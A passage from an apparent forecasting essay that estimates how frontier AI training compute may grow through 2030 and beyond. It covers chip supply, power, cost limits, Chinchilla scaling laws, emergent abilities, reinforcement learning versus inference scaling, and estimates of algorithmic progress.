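*AI in 2030* forecast a slightly smaller run, of 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, although it is only 200 times Epoch's own estimate for Grok 4. The cluster would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. The run would need about 10 gigawatts, which is more power than the 2024 analysis assumed for a larger run. Shorter runs could explain most of the difference, because the 2024 analysis expected runs of about seven months, while reports from 2025 suggested that leading developers had settled on about two months.

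Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is almost exactly on the 2024 path. Fourfold growth a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 gives about 9 × 10²⁶ by September 2026. Astra falls below a trend line drawn from GPT-4, but much of that gap already existed by the summer of 2024.

Chip production has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that this total had tripled during the year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, the total will pass 100 million in 2027 and annual sales will pass it in 2028. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that world production would have to reach about 100 million by 2030 to support a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. New sources of chips are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power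 of the Google TPUs shipped by their manufacturer, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

A single data centre can now handle a training run well beyond Astra's size. The largest known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. Running at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it could carry out 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about four times Astra's total. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 10²⁸ FLOP on the same assumptions. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would total about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

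Power supply for the leading developers is also growing faster than Epoch AI's 2024 estimates implied. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Not all of that power would go to one training run, and OpenAI's forecast is not neutral evidence because the company needs the power.

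### Why growth might slow

Each tenfold increase takes longer to build than the one before, according to an Epoch AI analysis based on data up to mid-2025. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion cluster may need a new data centre, which takes one to two years. A cluster costing $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large data centre with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. These delays accumulate because cautious investors want to see the returns from one step before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year per tenfold increase, although its analysis also uses a figure of eight months. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion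 dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and the delays would push that to around 2035.

This hasn't shown up in spending yet. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, whereas the analysis had assumed growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Investors seem to have paid for more compute before seeing returns on what they had already spent. The analysis applies to a laboratory's whole stock of compute, so the compute used in single training runs could grow faster than the stock for a year or two by taking a larger share of it.

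There is also a limit on how long a run should last. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run loses to a shorter one that finishes on the same day. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length T that has to finish on a fixed date then achieves

effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Leading runs have lengthened by 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027. Faster progress in algorithms would bring the limit down.

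Developers may already have stopped lengthening their training runs. Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, argued in a 2025 podcast that six months is too long to wait before starting to turn a model into a product. She estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold. She and Sevilla, Epoch's director, who was also on the podcast, still expected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Growth at those rates from Grok 4 in mid-2025 gives between 8 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is consistent with their forecast.

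The leading developers' compute is also growing faster than the industry that supplies it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

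Spending can't grow like that for long unless AI revenue becomes enormous. Even at the 70% annual growth of recent years, $1 trillion in 2026 becomes more than $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of today's world output. If spending levelled off, the compute bought each year would grow only because chips improve, by about 1.5-fold a year. Each order of magnitude would then take three to four times as long as it does with growth of 3.5- to 5-fold. Lower chip prices, which Nvidia's profit margins allow, could partly offset the slowdown for a while. Such a slowdown would most likely come between 2027 and 2029, when the cost of a leading cluster passes $100 billion.

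### Three paths to the end of 2030

The paths below start from Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 and run for about 4.3 years, at constant rates.

| Annual growth | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | 100 times Astra | 10,000 times Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2031 | 2036 |
| 1.7-fold | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2035 | 2044 |

On the fast path, runs reach a size that Epoch AI said in 2024 was feasible. This path's growth rate roughly matches that of the largest data centres, whose record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The middle path follows chip sales and leads to a run the size of the one described in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. That run would take about 100 days on 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and draw 10 gigawatts. The slow path continues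 the pace of growth between Grok 4 and Astra. Time horizons would lengthen more slowly on this path, considerably delaying AI's ability to complete month-long tasks.

Growth is unlikely to be constant. If training runs grew 3.5-fold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, they would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, slightly below the middle path. A hundredfold increase would come around the start of 2033.

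The slow path is based on only two estimates. If the one for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of three, the annual pace could be anything from a decline to 4.4-fold growth. Starting from Grok 3 instead gives 1.9-fold growth a year, so the slow pace isn't due to Grok 4 alone, but xAI made both models. Some developers disclose nothing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest undisclosed run of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and that a 2028 model will use 2 × 10²⁸. The first figure implies about 2.6-fold growth in the roughly one year since Grok 4, and the second is well above even the fast path. Both are one writer's inferences from hardware, and no developer has confirmed them.

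Developers also have other uses for their chips. Astra trained on about 100,000 GB200s, each worth around 2.7 H100s, so the run occupied the equivalent of only a sixth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that they never released. If a company like OpenAI raised the share it spends on final runs from 10% to 40%, its largest run could grow fourfold without new chips.

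A company that put more of its chips into one training run would have fewer for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 might have tied up half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for customers and experiments. That pressure has continued, with Epoch AI estimating in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

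Training has also shifted toward reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to writing these attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. As developers move chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, their spending on training can therefore grow quickly while the FLOP count grows slowly or not at all.

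The middle path seems the best guess for the largest run, and the fast path is possible as long as developers can increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that in late 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If OpenAI trained on all 400,000 GPUs it plans to bring online next, for as long as it trained Astra, the run would use nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The slow path would require developers to keep building at this pace while putting a shrinking share of their chips into their largest runs.

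### Will developers choose to keep scaling?

All of these paths need funding, and investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the selling partly to worries about financing and returns on AI spending.

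Existing contracts, however, favour continued growth. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments when it filed to go public (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). A developer that can't raise money will renegotiate or default on such commitments. But a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open by 2028 are already under construction or contract. A lasting fall in share prices would threaten the clusters planned for 2029 and 2030 more, because they still need financing.

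Developers might also slow down on purpose. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its leading models for two weeks because its safety systems couldn't keep up. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

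A single delay, such as Anthropic's six-week one, has little effect on a compute path. Six weeks would lower the end-2030 figure on the fast path by about 13%, and only if every leading developer waited. Repeated delays have a larger effect because they lower the growth rate. If a developer makes a 3.5-fold jump every year, adding three months to each generation reduces growth to about 2.7-fold a year, close to the middle path. A binding agreement or law could slow growth in this way.

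### Three to six more factors of ten after 2030

Starting from 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, three more orders of magnitude would reach 10³² and six would reach 10³⁵. Cost alone rules out getting there quickly. At 2030 prices, a cluster a thousand times as powerful as the $200 billion one would cost $200 trillion, well above the world's annual output. If chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall to about $3.7 trillion by 2040. Investors might pay that if AI were doing a substantial part of the work for which employers worldwide pay roughly $60 trillion a year. A further thousandfold increase by 2050 would cost about $69 trillion, even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

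Other limits come up at about the same scale. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a run of 10³² FLOP needs 18 quadrillion tokens, near the top of Epoch AI's range for all the usable text, images and video in 2030. Communication delays would also force developers to redesign their clusters at that scale. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts that data will run short much sooner. The model it projects for 2028 already gets less than a quarter of the data it could use, and returns fall when data is short.

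Chips can't keep getting more efficient indefinitely, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, so even if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, a 20,000-fold improvement would be possible in principle. Practical chip designs probably have much less room to improve. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that finds room for at least a 50-fold improvement. If efficiency keeps rising at the recent rate of 28% a year, it will grow 3.4-fold between 2025 and 2030, well short of 50-fold.

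If efficiency gains stopped at 50-fold, a further gain of about 15-fold would remain possible after 2030. A training run a thousand times larger than the 10-gigawatt run of 2030, over the same length of time, would then draw about 680 gigawatts, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts that the United States generated in 2023. A run a million times larger would need about 260 times the electricity the world uses today.

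## What does each tenfold increase in compute buy?

Ten times the training compute, split well between a larger model and more text, reduces the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by about 30%. Researchers have measured this relationship over many orders of magnitude, and it is the best-established link between compute and capability. But users care about what a model can do, and new abilities appear much less regularly as prediction error falls.

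### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the models' final errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, which measures prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

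E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

Training compute C is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. Raising N by 1% cuts the parameter term by α% of its value, while the matching 1% cut in D raises the data term by β% of its value. At the best split, these changes cancel out:

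α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

L − E is the reducible error. With the 2022 values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the last exponent is −0.155, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a 30% fall.

Because α and β are similar, parameters and text should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had recommended that developers with ten times the compute use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

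### How firm are the constants?

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their constants differed from the 2022 ones, mainly because the original fitting software had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The corrected constants imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

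The corrected values are α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible error instead of 30%. E also rises, from 1.69 to 1.82. The table applies both sets of constants to runs with the best split.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error, 2022 constants | Total error, 2022 constants | Reducible error, corrected | Total error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
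| 10²³ | 0.295 | 1.989 | 0.215 | 2.032 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 1.838 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁷ (about GPT-6 Astra) | 0.071 | 1.764 | 0.042 | 1.859 |
| 10²⁹ | 0.035 | 1.728 | 0.018 | 1.835 |
| 10³¹ | 0.017 | 1.710 | 0.008 | 1.825 |

Four more tenfold increases in compute after Astra leave 24% of the reducible error with the 2022 constants and 19% with the corrected ones. But the corrected formula starts with less reducible error, so total error falls by only 0.034, compared with 0.054 with the 2022 constants. These figures describe 2022 training methods, and newer methods reach a given error with less compute.

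Both columns also extend the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest run, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

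The disagreement is large partly because the curve is flat. With the 2022 exponent, multiplying compute by 146 only about halves the reducible error. So a forecast of the error can be roughly right even when the forecast of the compute needed to reach it is off by a factor of a hundred.

Small experiments only help if researchers do them carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a scaling law in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after tuning training settings such as the learning rate. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Even with 256, small errors added up when they extrapolated.

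### From error to test scores

A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in exam scores. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's total error only 1.3% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, which is more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

Large improvements on the few tokens that matter most can barely change the average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, and a better model assigns those tokens a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The average error falls by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. That is only a fifth of the drop between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ FLOP in the corrected column, but users would notice that the model had learned to follow the argument.

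Error is still a useful guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that models with equal error on the same data have equal abilities, even if their size and design differ. This relationship changes when the data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute on different text can perform differently on the same task.

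As compute grows, test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again as they approach the 100% limit. For example, on a logistic curve (a standard S-shape) that rises by about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest, a tenfold increase takes one model from 50% to 69% but another only from 90% to 95%. The second model's error rate has halved, which may be worth as much to users as the first model's gain.

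In Epoch AI's 2025 report, scores rose by about 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and by 19 points on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by about 20 points on GPQA and 26 on MATH. Both gains match the trend for a roughly 25-fold increase in compute.

Those slopes are averages over very different models. On GPQA, the R² between compute and score was 0.45, so compute accounted for less than half of the variation. The rest came from differences in data, methods and how developers divided their compute. Compute predicts scores better when one laboratory scales up one recipe than when the models come from different laboratories.

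The results also depend on which tasks researchers choose. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As error fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

That result is a reason not to trust a single curve, but it is weaker evidence about scaling over several orders of magnitude. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study because the models' error rates were too similar, but it did show a trend in another study with a wider range. Commonsense QA showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. Many of these models were small, with at most a billion parameters in one of the studies. Tasks on which models have made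 no progress yet are harder to forecast because there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Are the returns to scale poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks they are. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he predicts that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next model or two speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale.

In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, total error fell as the 0.05th power of compute, so halving it took 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a smaller factor, about 50, because it counts only the error that can be removed. Halving that error again takes another 50 times the compute and removes half as much. Engineers would normally call a method with such returns inefficient.

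But the value of what a model can do doesn't have to follow the error curve. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and its total error was only around 5% lower according to the corrected formula, but it was much more useful. Epoch AI's 2025 report estimated that revenue at leading AI companies was growing about threefold a year. Training compute was growing 4.3-fold a year, so revenue rose five to six times for each tenfold increase in compute. Some of that growth came from better methods and products, but it does show that customers have been willing to pay much more for models with only slightly lower error.

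*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic points out that language models already beat humans at predicting the next token, so getting better at it needn't bring them closer to human ability elsewhere. The believer replies that good prediction requires understanding. For example, to continue a passage of *The Selfish Gene*, a model needs some grasp of evolution. The sceptic also cites a rough estimate that a model would need 10³⁵ FLOP to write a scientific paper reliably. GPT-6 Astra has since helped prove a new theorem about prime numbers with about a hundred-millionth of that compute. The estimate was a poor guide because it relied on deriving an ability directly from prediction error.

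Ord is right about how much compute it takes to lower error. His argument is weaker as a forecast of when models will stop becoming more useful, because that depends on what the remaining improvements are worth. If a model's answers become valuable only above some threshold of quality, a small improvement that crosses it can justify a huge cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't.

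### What "hitting a wall" can mean

In December 2024, Willison (2024) described a new dominant view, that model scaling was dead and that giving models more compute at the time of use had replaced it. Epoch AI's 2025 report separates several claims that people make when they say scaling has hit a wall:

- Extra compute no longer reduces prediction error as the scaling law predicts. Epoch AI found little public evidence for this.
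- Error keeps falling, but scores on useful tasks disappoint. Journalists reported this from inside leading laboratories, yet GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 scored roughly where the trend put them.
- Scaling works as well as before, but the next step is too expensive or there isn't enough power, chips or data. Epoch AI accepted this claim, but not as a barrier before 2030.
- Developers get more from spending compute on reasoning than on larger training runs. Epoch AI expected them to scale both, because a better-trained model does more with the same compute at the time of use.

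A laboratory that goes two years without releasing a much larger model could be facing any of these problems, so the gap between releases is weak evidence for each one. The forecast also depends on which problem it is. If the scaling law failed, more money wouldn't help, whereas a shortage of power would only delay the next model.

### When fresh text runs out

If data runs short and D stops growing, extra compute can only make the model larger, and the formula implies that error can't fall below E + B/D^β. Suppose a developer runs out of fresh text at 50 trillion tokens, about the optimal amount for a 10²⁷ FLOP run under the corrected formula. Using ten thousand times as much compute would then leave 51% of that run's reducible error, compared with 19% if the supply of text had kept pace. Even an infinitely large model would leave 49%.

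In experiments from 2023 with less than a trillion tokens, training on the same text about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much text, and up to about 15 repetitions still gave some benefit. If that also holds for 50 trillion tokens, which nobody has shown publicly, five repetitions would cut the remaining error in the example from 51% to 31%. The benefit may be smaller for very large collections because they already contain many explanations of the same facts in different words.

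The formula also assumes that new text is as good as the text already used. Developers have good reason to use the best text first, so the next ten trillion tokens may improve a model less than the previous ten trillion. Epoch AI wrote in a 2025 report that general public text could run out before 2027.

Of the possible substitutes, synthetic data are most useful where software can check the answers. A developer has a model attempt many problems, then trains it on only the correct solutions. Patel's believer said that a model that solves one problem in a hundred produces enough correct solutions to learn to solve ten, and then ninety. His sceptic objected that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning models overcame much of that objection within about a year, at least in mathematics and programming. The objection is stronger for work whose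 quality is difficult to check.

A larger model can also write training text for a smaller one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but someone has to train the larger model first, so it is less useful to a laboratory that already has the best model.

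### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers of reasoning models can also put compute into reinforcement learning, or RL, and into longer reasoning each time someone uses the model.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares scaling RL compute with scaling inference compute, using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% with RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

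Other estimates put 100 times the pre-training on a par with 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference, Ord concludes that the following are roughly equivalent:

100 × pre-training ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

The pre-training figure is the size of the step that used to separate one GPT version from the next. Ord thinks RL does so badly because it gives the model little information. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right.

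Developers' first gains from scaling RL took little extra compute because they had used so little RL before. If RL takes 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much RL adds only about 9% to the total. Once RL equals pre-training, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested the company had reached that point in July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also expected RL growth to slow. Compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every few months, but once it made up most of the training compute, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

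In October 2025, Ord concluded that the industry might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that his evidence was limited, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the charts contained few points. Better algorithms can also change how much each tenfold increase in compute improves performance. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as an older one.

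Progress doesn't seem to have stalled since then, judging by the jump in METR's time horizon up to early 2026 and Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score. These results show that a poor exponent for one use of compute is a bad predictor of the whole system's progress. Better data, longer reasoning and larger training runs may explain much of the gain, so RL itself may still scale poorly.

### Training a model or running it

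Ord is also concerned about cost, because a developer pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that most of the recent improvement comes from long reasoning, the more expensive of the two. In one of his examples, a reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times longer than before, and the extra length contributed more to its score than the RL itself.

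However, the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At tenfold per year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly on real work, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

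Each new ability therefore starts out expensive and scarce, then spreads. Forecasters who assume that inference costs stay fixed will underestimate how widely people use last year's abilities. If they ignore those costs, they will overestimate how many copies of the newest model can run at once.

Developers also often use extra training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model, by training a smaller model on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising error with a fixed amount of training compute. By the corrected formula, a model with half the parameters reaches the same error with 2.5 times the text, so training takes 26% more compute but producing each token takes half as much. The smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger one would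 have trained on. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to be about equal to its training compute, which means processing about three times its training tokens, well past that break-even point.

Because of this choice, a leading model's prediction error may be higher than the lowest its training compute could achieve. A tenfold increase in compute may go partly toward making a model better and partly toward making it cheaper to run, and test scores measure only the improvement in quality.

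### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's more recent review gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is higher still.

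The difference is partly in what they measure. MIRI tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a level of ability, including levels that other models reached long before. Developers who are catching up can learn from stronger models through distillation, which the leading developer can't do. So a 60-fold rate for followers doesn't mean that the best models gain 60-fold in effective compute each year.

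The evidence is also poor. Few developers disclose their training compute, benchmarks soon become too easy, and few public figures cover post-training. Epoch AI's review mentions a calculation based on GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. Compounded over a year, that fivefold gain becomes 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million. Better training data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered or model-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

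Researchers also dispute whether better methods help equally at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, all the improvements they tested reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

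Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending these curves to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to the Transformer and Chinchilla's better split between parameters and text made up 88% of that gain, counted in orders of magnitude, and both matter more at larger scale.

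If that is right, some apparent progress in methods came from old ideas becoming more useful as compute increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how an observer could mistake the widening lead of one good algorithm for a steady flow of new ones. Most of that improvement would not have appeared without more compute.

Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but doubts that it explains everything. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results at 10²³ means extrapolating by about six orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data themselves. Models improved considerably during 2025 even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if methods improve only with scale.

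Whether gains from better methods depend on time or on scale matters most in scenarios where compute growth slows. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, each tenfold increase in compute comes with about a sixfold gain from better methods. If training compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 4.3 years. Over that period, methods that improve with time would add a factor of about 120, while methods whose gains depend entirely on scale would still add about six. The 2025 results suggest that the truth is between these cases, but no published experiment at the scale of leading models shows where.

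## Which abilities can appear that no trend line shows?

Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score only once it has started to rise. A model that guesses on a four-option exam gets about 25%. If it still gets 25% with ten times the compute, forecasters can't tell from those scores how much more compute the first gain will take. Once a score starts rising, further scaling usually raises it predictably. Epoch AI therefore described the projections in its 2025 report as a "minimal baseline". They cover tasks on which models already improve with scale and leave out those on which models still score near zero, so a scenario that includes only the projected abilities will miss any that appear later.

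### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, across several orders of magnitude of compute, then scored well above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10²³ FLOP.

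Researchers can mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in design. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the major design changes they had suggested.

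The amount of compute at which an ability appears varies between models. A mid-sized PaLM model scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had scored near chance, although it was trained with less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. One gives a point only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

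When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump in performance became a smooth rise. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance under the original scoring rule. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives each option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

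### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. The table shows how that probability changes when each generation of models halves the error rate per step.

| Error per step | Average steps right, out of 50 | Chance of completing the task |
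|---|---|---|
| 16% | 42 | 0.02% |
| 8% | 46 | 1.5% |
| 4% | 48 | 13% |
| 2% | 49 | 36% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 49.75 | 78% |

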